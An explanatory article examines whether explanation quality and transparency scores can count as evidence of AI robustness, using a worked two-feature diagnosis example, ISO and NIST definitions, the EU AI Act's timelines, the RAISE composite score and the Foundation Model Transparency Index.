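# Explainability and transparency as measures of AI robustness

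## What robustness, explanation and transparency mean

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. A road-sign detector is robust to weather if it reads signs in fog about as well as in sunshine. Explainability and transparency concern how much people can find out about a system, including how it was made and why it produces its outputs. Standards bodies, regulators and researchers have proposed counting the quality of a system's explanations, or the system's openness, towards its robustness. These proposals are hard to judge without fixed definitions, because usage differs between documents. In some standards, for example, "stability" refers to a model's outputs, while in much of the research it refers to the model's explanations.

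### Robustness and the performance drop

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", a definition taken from an international technical specification. NIST adds that the system should limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses stricter wording in ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on testing neural networks that ISO (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025. The draft defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No tester can try every circumstance, and in practice the draft requires an organisation to write down the system's intended domain of use and the unusual conditions of interest,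 and to test against those.

The most direct test is a subtraction:

performance drop = performance under expected conditions − performance under changed conditions

Performance can be any score that suits the task, such as the share of correct answers. Under the ISO draft, testers choose a threshold before the test, and the system counts as robust to a change if that change lowers its performance by less than the threshold.

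Testers can average the drops in accuracy across many kinds of change. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical AI models in *MedFM-Robust*. They degraded scans with forty types of disturbance, such as motion blur and the streaks that metal leaves in CT images, at up to five levels of severity. Of the five models compared on questions about medical images, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but also the largest average drop, 36.1 points. MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, lost 3.1 points.

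A small drop in performance doesn't prove that a model is good, though, because a program that guesses at random does no worse when the images are corrupted. Nor does a better score on corrupted images prove that the drop is smaller. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) compared generations of image classifiers. Error on clean photographs fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50, which also scored about a quarter lower on an index of errors on corrupted photographs. Yet the extra error that corruption caused had hardly shrunk, so ResNet-50 did better on corrupted photographs because it was more accurate overall. Comparing two models therefore requires both the drop and the level of performance that remains after it.

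### How conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides these shifts according to what happens to the features that do not determine the right answer. When the task is to recognise aeroplanes, for example, these features include an aeroplane's colour and whether it is parked or flying.

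In a diversity shift, the test data come from a region of inputs unseen in training, while the rule linking input to answer stays the same. The ISO draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany and then used by Austrians, who have some words and pronunciations of their own. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, create the same situation in tabular data by removing a connected region from the training data and testing on that region. For example, a house-price model might be trained without any houses of between 100 and 150 square metres and then tested on houses of that size.

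In a correlation shift, a feature that predicted the answer in training no longer does so in use, though the inputs may look familiar. Suppose a company's mail filter has learned to treat messages sent at night as spam. This works well until the company hires staff in another time zone, after which being sent at night no longer indicates that a message is spam. A feature like the hour of sending, which predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut.

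Ye and colleagues put numbers on both. Let p be the distribution of the data in training and q the distribution in use, and let z stand for a value of the features that do not determine the answer y. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two settings

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both, with the sum running over the possible answers y

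Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. The square root keeps values that rarely occur in one of the settings from dominating the result. ISO also counts a rise in the share of male speakers from 50% to 80% as a robustness concern, since a speech recogniser that handles men and women unequally well will then perform differently overall. If the link between sound and word stays fixed for each sex, both formulas give zero for this change.

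Other tests start from a single input and alter it. Image corruption is the damage that weather, cameras and file formats do to pictures, and fog in front of a road camera is an everyday case. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated fifteen types, from snow to heavy JPEG compression, and scored a classifier f by its average accuracy over them:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

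An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that somebody chooses to make the model err. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites altered images of stop signs that classifiers took for speed limit signs. Here the average is of little interest, because an attacker will look for the change that does most damage. The usual measure is a minimum:

adversarial robustness = lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y, over all changes δ smaller than a set budget

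Calling a model "robust" is therefore incomplete without specifying the kind of shift, and the same applies to claims that interpretable models are more robust. Ye and colleagues tested a range of training methods meant to improve performance under shift, and most beat ordinary training on at most one of two kinds of dataset, those dominated by diversity shift and those dominated by correlation shift.

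### Transparency and the qualities of an explanation

Transparency is how much information about a system, its development and its outputs is available to the people who use or oversee it. NIST includes information beyond the model itself, such as design decisions, training data, and who decided to deploy the system and when. ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, is a taxonomy of such information, organized around the needs of different stakeholders (ISO, 2025). NIST points out that transparency does not guarantee accuracy, security or fairness, but that outsiders will struggle to tell whether an opaque system has any of these qualities.

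An explanation is a narrower concept, an account of how a model arrives at its outputs. One common form, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. For a photograph, these numbers make a heat map over the pixels. Many attributions are post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a finished model that was not designed to be readable. A model that is interpretable by design needs no such method, because its makers have constrained its computation so that a person can read it. A generalised additive model, for instance, adds up one curve per feature, and a person can plot and inspect each curve. ISO (2025) makes the same distinction between readable models and separate explanation methods in ISO/IEC TS 6254, its technical specification on explainability.

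Researchers judge explanations by several qualities. Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the input or the model changes slightly. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. The last two are easy to confuse. A heat map that highlights the tumour on a scan can convince a radiologist even if the model based its answer on the corner of the image. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows an influential 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Faithfulness is also harder to check than plausibility. Researchers can test plausibility by asking people, but they cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they rely on proxies to assess faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models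 with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

### A diagnosis model at two hospitals

A very small example can show how a model may have one of these qualities without another. A patient either has a disease (y = +1) or does not (y = −1), and the two cases are equally common. The model receives two features. Lesion size, x₁, follows a normal distribution centred on y with standard deviation 1, on a scale where 0 is the midpoint between typical healthy and typical diseased patients. The scanner marker, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has no medical meaning. At the training hospital it equals y in 95% of cases, perhaps because staff send suspected cases to one machine. At a new hospital it equals y in only 50% of cases, so it does not help with diagnosis. Given y, lesion size and the marker are independent.

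The model computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ and takes the sign of the result as its diagnosis.

We calculate its accuracy for a patient with the disease; the calculation for a healthy patient is symmetric. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a.

If the marker is right (x₂ = +1), the diagnosis is correct when 2x₁ + 3 > 0, or x₁ > −1.5. Since x₁ is centred on 1, this happens with probability Φ(2.5) = 0.994.

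If the marker is wrong (x₂ = −1), the diagnosis is correct only when 2x₁ − 3 > 0, or x₁ > 1.5, which has probability 1 − Φ(0.5) = 0.309.

The hospitals differ in how often each case arises. A model that uses only the sign of x₁ is correct with probability Φ(1) = 0.841 at every hospital.

| | Marker equals diagnosis | Accuracy of 2x₁ + 3x₂ | Accuracy of x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 95% | 0.95 × 0.994 + 0.05 × 0.309 = 96.0% | 84.1% |
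| New hospital | 50% | 0.50 × 0.994 + 0.50 × 0.309 = 65.1% | 84.1% |

Performance drops by about 31 points for the model with the marker and does not drop for the model without it. Both values of the marker occur at both hospitals, so the diversity shift is 0 and the change between hospitals is purely a correlation shift, which is 0.45 by the formula of Ye and colleagues. At a third hospital where the marker pointed the wrong way in 95% of cases, the accuracy of the model with the marker would fall to 34.3%, well below guessing.

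With these distributions, the best possible rule at the training hospital weights lesion size by 2 and the marker by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Even a competent learning procedure would therefore end up very close to the model's weights of 2 and 3, and every test on held-back patients from the same hospital would confirm the choice. Including the marker improves the model's accuracy as long as the marker is right more than about 78% of the time.

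The failing model is also fully readable. It has only two weights, and the marker's is the larger. Its feature attributions are the two terms of the sum. For a diseased patient with x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = −1, lesion size contributes +2.4 and the marker contributes −3. The total is −0.6, so the model wrongly reports no disease. This explanation is perfectly faithful, but a doctor would find it implausible. The doctor would prefer a heat map that showed only the lesion, which would be unfaithful because it omitted the marker.

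Larger models behave in much the same way. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers to recognise clothing against photographic backgrounds, and planted shortcuts in the training pictures: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The square imitates the markers and borders that researchers have found in pictures of skin lesions. As the share of training pictures in which the shortcut matched the item rose towards 95%, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same shortcut and fell on pictures where the shortcut was random.

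### Three claims about explanation and robustness

Proposals to count explanation towards robustness can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

The strongest reading treats explanation quality as part of robustness. The ISO draft leans towards this reading by listing "relevance" as a robustness property, which testers judge by using interpretability techniques to see whether an output rests on acceptable inputs. On this reading, the diagnosis model is deficient even before anyone uses it at a new hospital, because it relies on a scanner marker. No experiment could refute this reading, because it is a claim about what "robustness" should mean. It would still be a poor definition if it led testers to pass systems whose performance collapses or fail systems whose performance holds.

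Explanation quality could instead be evidence of robustness. This is an empirical claim: models with better explanations should show smaller performance drops. The diagnosis model is a counterexample to any simple version of the claim, because its explanations are completely faithful and it still loses 31 points. Its explanations do show a large weight on the marker, but that warns only a reader who knows that the marker has nothing to do with the disease. Making explanations more plausible also did little for robustness in experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues. Training models directly to produce explanations centred on the clothing raised the share of importance falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points.

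More modestly, explanations may help people make models robust. NIST, for example, says that explainable systems "can be debugged and monitored more easily". To repair the diagnosis model, an engineer only has to read the two weights, recognise the marker and delete it. Accuracy then rises from 65.1% to 84.1% at the new hospital and falls by about 12 points at the old one. An engineer with a network of millions of weights has to work from a post hoc explanation, which may be unfaithful. Even a faithful explanation helps only if the engineer notices the shortcut and finds a way to stop the model using it.

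## How standards and regulators tie explanation to robustness

Official documents differ on how explanation relates to robustness. The ISO draft comes closest to making explanation part of robustness. A 2020 report from the European Commission's research service treats explanations as evidence about a model's weaknesses. NIST and the EU's AI Act treat explanation and robustness as separate qualities that a good system should have.

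### Relevance in the ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show how a network behaves across a range of inputs. The December 2025 draft of Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate that behaviour from many test cases. It also describes four properties that an organisation can use to specify how a robust system should respond to a change.

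| Property | What the tester checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same | A few typos do not alter a classifier's verdict on a product review |
| Sensitivity | The output or the model's confidence changes only within set limits | Adding a positive phrase to a review does not make the model much less confident that the review is positive |
| Reachability | A system that acts step by step can or cannot arrive at certain states | A delivery robot never ends up on the motorway |
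| Relevance | The output rests on acceptable inputs | A diagnosis rests on the lesion and not on the scanner marker |

Stability, sensitivity and reachability concern what a system does, whereas relevance concerns why it does it. A system can therefore fail on relevance even when all its outputs are correct. The diagnosis model from the previous section computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ from lesion size (x₁) and the scanner marker (x₂). For a diseased patient with a lesion size of 0.5 and a marker of +1, lesion size contributes +1 and the marker +3, so the model correctly reports the disease. A tester who looked at the attributions would still object, because three quarters of the total came from the marker.

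A stability test on lesion size would instead count the model's reliance on the shortcut as a strength, because it protects the diagnosis from noise in the medical evidence. For this patient, measured lesion size would have to fall by 2.0 units before the model changed its diagnosis, compared with 0.5 for a model that used lesion size alone. There is therefore good reason to want something like relevance in a robustness assessment.

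The draft's procedure is harder to defend. The tester applies an interpretability technique to each input, and a person judges whether the result is acceptable. ISO acknowledges that each result is valid for only one input and that explanations can vary widely between inputs, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about a whole domain of images or recordings. The judgement is also subjective, and ISO warns that generalising from it amplifies the person's bias.

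The draft's seventh clause sets out the statistical measures, and ISO assigns none of them to relevance. The tester compares performance drops with a preset threshold. For targeted tests, such as the one with typos, the tester calculates the percentage of failures, which ISO recommends for stability, sensitivity and reachability. Methods that estimate the smallest change able to flip a decision are for stability and sensitivity. Other methods estimate the probability that a network violates a robustness property, or compare the geometry of different networks' outputs. An organisation that wants to test relevance must therefore devise its own measure and pass mark, so two assessors could follow the draft and reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

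Spain's agency for supervising AI, AESIA, also includes relevance in its advice to companies. Its *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide for providers of high-risk systems, extends the four properties from neural networks to other kinds of model. AESIA wants companies to use relevance to confirm that a system's accuracy "is supported by the correct factors". A person can check this, or software can compare the explanations with previously validated references. AESIA accepts that two models may rely on different factors and both be valid, so it asks companies that compare models to have a way of resolving discrepancies, such as a vote. A vote is a weak safeguard because models trained on the same data are likely to have learned the same shortcut.

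One of AESIA's examples shows where a relevance check would be useful. A system detects false reports, and the concern is that certain keywords will trigger a category and cause it to dismiss a genuine complaint. AESIA treats this as a matter of sensitivity. Testers make copies of each complaint, change 5% of the words at random, and check whether the classification stays the same. But any particular word remains unchanged in about 95% of the copies, so a model that relied entirely on one keyword could pass with a low failure rate. A faithful feature attribution on the original complaint would rank that keyword first.

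### Explanations as evidence about weaknesses

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre linked explainability to robustness before the Commission had proposed an AI law. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) called explainability a concept "of paramount importance" for assessing how reliable a model is and how exposed it is to failure. They argued that learning algorithms are good at extracting correlations from data, but with no strong guarantee that these correlations are meaningful or reflect real causes. The complexity of deep networks often prevents people from inspecting these correlations. An explanation would let an assessor see which ones a model uses, and some will look unlikely to hold.

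Hamon and colleagues made a moderate version of the claim that explanation is evidence of robustness, without saying that models with better explanations fail less often. They recommended standard methods for assessing robustness, adapted to the training data and the context of use. Separately, they recommended explainability by design for systems that could harm people's fundamental rights.

The diagnosis model shows that even the moderate version has a limit. Suppose an assessor counts the patients for whom the marker outweighs lesion size in the attributions. These are the patients whose lesion size lies between −1.5 and 1.5, about 69% of the total. The figure is the same at all three hospitals, although the model is 96% accurate at the training hospital, 65% at the new hospital and 34% at the third. The attributions show that the model depends on the marker, but no explanation of the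 model can show how far accuracy will drop at a hospital, because that depends on how the marker behaves there.

### Robustness and explanation as separate qualities

The NIST framework divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics. It places robustness under "valid and reliable", which it treats as a necessary condition for the rest. "Explainable and interpretable" and "accountable and transparent" are two separate characteristics, and NIST presents the second as relating to all the others. NIST also distinguishes three terms that many writers use interchangeably. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user.

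Under NIST's scheme, good explanations do not count towards a system's robustness. NIST warns that transparency guarantees neither accuracy nor security, and it considers an inaccurate system undesirable even if it is secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent. It claims only that explanations help people make systems robust, by making them easier to debug, document and audit. NIST does not say how much explanations help, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

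*Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis*, by Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra, proposes arranging the same qualities in layers, with data and model design at the bottom, human feedback in the middle and explainability at the top. Robustness underpins every layer. Explanations can help expose fragility in a model. Heat maps computed from the model's gradients, for example, may reveal that it has picked up an unintended cue. Zuluaga and colleagues add that these maps are themselves sensitive to changes in the input.

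ISO has a broader document of the same type as NIST's, ISO/IEC 25059. It is a quality model, a structured list of the characteristics by which people can judge AI systems. It makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability and uses a separate term, "functional correctness", for how well a system performs its task. This arrangement resembles NIST's, but the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which cites the quality model, lists relevance among the robustness properties. Together, the two documents make relevance part of robustness and robustness part of reliability, so a system that gave correct outputs on unacceptable grounds would count as less reliable. Under NIST's arrangement, the same fault would count against explainability, or would not count until it caused errors.

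These texts are still changing. ISO says readers may not yet refer to its 24029-3 draft as an International Standard. By July 2026, NIST had posted a notice that its framework was being revised. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists ISO/IEC 25059 as under development, although a 2023 edition already exists.

### What the AI Act requires

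The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its requirements on transparency and robustness apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select staff or as safety components in products.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations deploying them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that they have tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

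Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not require explanations. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of each and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers can achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. The Act's preamble, which AESIA quotes, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside set boundaries. Systems that go on learning in use need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.

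The two articles are therefore connected through disclosure. If the maker of the diagnosis model knew that accuracy fell by 31 points wherever the scanner marker no longer predicted the diagnosis, Article 13 would require it to tell the hospitals. Disclosure would not make the model more robust, but a hospital could then decline to use it or test it on local patients first. This would improve safety without relying on heat maps.

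Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The legal terms do not exactly match technical usage, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the two in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a useful standard must specify which aspect of performance should hold steady and against which disturbances, and that both depend on the use case, the data and the model. It also argues that the planned standards are still too general to do this.

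The harmonised standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The delay helped lead the European Union to postpone Articles 13 and 15. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the slow preparation of standards as a reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The two articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics,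 and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

The European standard on robustness has gone back to an early stage. In December 2025, AESIA told companies to look out for prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", as the foundational standard for assessing both. The standards bodies have since rearranged the series. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as "Transparency", between parts on logging and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4. Robustness is now Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026. The entry from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists no draft for it. DIN's separate entry for Part 2 still has the old title, but its abstract is about transparency. It gives a draft date of January 2027.

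The new numbering matches the Commission's original request. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the Commission asked for standards on transparency and on robustness as separate items. European companies will probably see a draft on transparency well before one on robustness. Until then, they have a forthcoming legal duty, a Spanish guide that cites a part number since reassigned to another subject, and an ISO draft that has no measure for its relevance property.

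### How a combined score can hide a performance drop

Some researchers put explanation and robustness into a single score. Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, rate models on explainability, fairness, sustainability and robustness, using 21 metrics in all. They convert every metric to a scale on which 1 is ideal, average the metrics within each dimension, and then average the four dimensions:

responsibility score = (explainability + fairness + sustainability + robustness) / 4

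The explainability part begins with SHAP, a common method of post hoc feature attribution. Eight metrics then measure how stable, faithful and concise the attributions are, and whether they change, as they should, when testers degrade the model. The robustness part has three components: the drop in accuracy when an attacker makes small changes to the inputs, an estimate of the smallest change that would cause an error, and a measure of how sensitive the model's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is to changes in the input.

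Nguyen and Do tested three types of neural network on three data sets. On German Credit, where the task is to predict credit risk, all three models had nearly the same F1 score (a measure of predictive performance), about 0.77.

| | Multilayer perceptron | Tabular ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop under attack | 5 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| Robustness | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
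| Explainability | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Sustainability | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Responsibility score | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The multilayer perceptron, the simplest of the three models, has the largest accuracy drop but the highest robustness score and the highest total. The Transformer loses the least accuracy but finishes last because it uses far more computation. The ResNet scores lower than the Transformer on robustness, explainability and fairness, but its efficiency gives it a higher total. None of the accuracy drops is large. Under the same scoring method, a high explainability score could offset low scores elsewhere just as easily.

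The accuracy drop is one of three robustness components, and robustness is one of four dimensions, so the drop carries a weight of 1/12. Explainability as a whole carries a weight of 1/4. If the perceptron's accuracy fell by 55 points under attack instead of 5, that would lower its total by 0.50/12, or about 0.042. If its explanations also improved, raising explainability from 0.54 to 0.74, that would add 0.20/4, or 0.050. The total would rise slightly, from 0.835 to 0.844, even though the model had become much less accurate under attack. This calculation holds the other two robustness components fixed, but a model this fragile would probably score worse on them too. The gain in explainability might also only reflect the scorer's choice of metrics, since explanation metrics often disagree.

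NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which suggests scoring a model by the lowest of its four dimensions instead of their average. Here, that would make the problem worse by widening the fragile model's lead over the perceptron. The perceptron's lowest dimension is explainability, at 0.54. In the altered version, the lowest is also explainability, at 0.74, because the two other components of the robustness score keep it from falling below 0.75.

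Nguyen and Do themselves regard the profile of four scores as more informative than the total. A reader of the profile would at least notice robustness falling from 0.91 to 0.75, but only the raw figure shows the 55-point loss. Indexes that grade developers on disclosure also add unlike items together, and a high total can accompany an equally poor result. The ISO draft's approach is safer because it requires testers to compare each performance drop with its own threshold. If the limit were 10 points, the altered perceptron would fail, however good its explanations were.

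## What transparency scores measure

A transparency score measures how much a developer discloses. A prominent example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on which other companies can build products. The index gives their developers a score out of 100. For transparency to count towards robustness, that score should help predict how well a model performs when conditions change.

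### From disclosures to a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about disclosure. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Each indicator has a rule for what a company must disclose and an example of a sufficient answer. For example, to earn the point for energy use, a company must state the amount to at least one significant figure and explain how it arrived at that figure.

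Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 out of 19 the year before. The team wrote reports on six more companies from public documents, using an AI agent to look for material that people had missed. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could contest its provisional scores or disclose more before the team added up the points:

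transparency score = number of indicators, out of 100, on which the company earned the point

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in any edition; the top scores in the two earlier editions were 54 and 85. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest in 2025, with 14 each, just above the record low of 12 that Amazon received in 2023. The fall in the average since 2024 is hard to interpret, because the researchers scored a different set of companies and rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies did disclose less, as AI21 Labs stopped reporting the size of its training data and OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power.

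The score also depends on how much effort a company puts into the assessment. The seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Some of this gap probably exists because the companies that stayed out are more secretive, but a company that takes part can also release information that outsiders could not have found. Scores rose by 9.71 points on average while companies were responding to their provisional results, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The researchers were still scoring the same models, so these gains do not measure how well the models work.

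### Indicators that concern robustness

None of the 100 indicators requires a company to report how its model performs outside the training conditions. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), came closer by including a point for a "trustworthiness evaluation". A company could earn it with one clear evaluation of robustness, reliability, interpretability or explainability, so a company that studied only its model's explanations would have received the same credit as one that measured performance drops. Three more indicators covered whether the company described its model's limitations, whether it demonstrated them to the public, and whether third parties could evaluate them.

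In 2025, the researchers merged limitations and trustworthiness into a group of five indicators on risks. The rule for the first includes a lack of robustness as one possible source of risk, but each company decides which risks to list. IBM's list, published alongside its scores in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, covers explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. All of these concern harmful outputs rather than a loss of performance. IBM earned one point for the list and another for publishing test results on those risks.

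IBM also discloses that a model must average at least 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, before it can be released. The ISO draft also uses preset thresholds, but they apply to drops in performance.

The capability and risk indicators that come closest to robustness produced very uneven results.

| What the company must disclose | Companies earning the point, out of 13 |
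|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test data | 0 |
| A list of the risks considered | 9 |
| Tests of the listed risks | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |

The missing figures on overlap between training data and test questions are a serious gap. A model trained on the test questions may be recalling the answers, and its score would then be poor evidence of how it handles new questions of the same kind, let alone unfamiliar conditions. IBM said it had not measured the overlap for its Granite 3 models but would do so for Granite 4.

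Companies earn these points for disclosing results, however poor. IBM's score of 8.12 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, counted towards the point for capability tests just as its 89.73 on the programming test HumanEval did. A company can sometimes earn a point without a result. One indicator requires risk scores from before and after the training meant to reduce those risks. IBM replied that it had not measured risk beforehand because its base model had not yet been trained to follow instructions and was unsuited to the tests. Stanford CRFM accepted the explanation and awarded the point. Wan and colleagues then count IBM among the three companies that disclose how effective their safety measures are.

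Two other indicators cover adversarial attacks on products that use the model. Companies score points for disclosing their defences, but they do not have to show how well the defences work.

A high total can also come mostly from disclosures unrelated to robustness. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 overall and OpenAI scored 35, but each earned four of the nine points for capabilities and risks. Writer's lead came from other subjects, such as computing resources (including energy and water use), where it earned all nine points and OpenAI earned none. Unlike Writer, OpenAI earned the point for publishing risk tests at release.

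### What model cards record about shift

Developers also publish test results in model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, training and performance. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. When Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, they wanted developers to report performance under a variety of conditions, including different groups of people, instruments and environments. A reader could then subtract one result from another to see how much performance drops between conditions.

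Current documents often fall well short of this. Wan and colleagues found that many companies publish a model card or technical report that omits essential facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. IBM's answers to the index are unusually detailed, but they give a single score for each capability test. The closest they come to a comparison is the pair of scores for HumanEval (89.73) and HumanEval+ (86.09). HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems but checks the solutions more thoroughly, so the 3.64-point gap reflects stricter marking, not a change in conditions.

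NIST recommends that documentation include details of the test method alongside accuracy figures. Developers often omit these details, even for tests of very serious risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 did no better than 11 of 23 on any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than 5 of 19. A developer could meet every criterion despite testing its model under only one set of conditions. But when the details are missing, outsiders cannot repeat the test under other conditions.

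### From disclosure to robustness

The diagnosis model from the first section shows why disclosure alone is poor evidence of robustness. If its developer published everything, including the two weights, the training records, the cost and the energy use, the developer would earn a very high transparency score, but the model would still lose 31 points of accuracy at the new hospital. A second developer might disclose nothing about a model that uses only lesion size and is more accurate there. If the new hospital chose between the two models by transparency score, it would buy the less accurate one.

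A better argument is that disclosure lets outsiders test and compare systems. An assessor could see from the first developer's records that all the patients came from one hospital, and would know to test the model at another. If the second developer allowed it, the new hospital could also test the secret model on its patients, but the hospital would not know which of its conditions were new to the model.

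The same problem arises with foundation models. Nobody can calculate a diversity shift without knowing something about the training data, which is what companies disclose least about. Wan and colleagues report an average score of 15% on the five indicators covering the data's size, languages, subject matter, accessibility and replicability. Eight of the thirteen companies earned no points. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned one each for stating the size of the data, which does not help a tester find unfamiliar inputs. Wan and colleagues expect disclosure to improve because the AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

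Outside testing is also less informative if the developer controls which results appear. IBM gives the operators of two public leaderboards early access to its models. They send IBM the results privately, and IBM can then keep them off the leaderboard. IBM earned a point for disclosing this arrangement, but the published results will probably look better than the full set.

Transparency and robustness could still be correlated, perhaps because developers who document their work carefully also test it carefully. Wan and colleagues compare transparency scores by business model, location and release strategy, among other things, but not with any measure of reliability. To look for a correlation, researchers would need performance drops for all thirteen models on the same tasks. With so few companies, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.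 Researchers would also have to control for the type of company, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand both documentation and dependable products.

Even if transparency scores and robustness were clearly correlated across companies, a company's score might be of little use in predicting how robust a particular model is. In tests by Cui and colleagues, corrupted medical images harmed Gemini 2.5 Flash far more than MedGemma. Google makes both models, but the index contains only one score for Google, a 41 for Gemini 2.5.

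### Openness and attackers

Some companies object that openness makes a system easier to attack. Google told the index team that figures on computing power, combined with details of the architecture and training data, could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its approach and find vulnerabilities. It also cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt material where a developer is likely to collect it. The concern is reasonable. For example, people with a full copy of a model can test attacks in private, where the developer cannot notice or block them.

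A change to the input that makes a model err will do so whether or not the developer has published anything. Publishing affects how quickly others, including attackers and independent testers, find that change.

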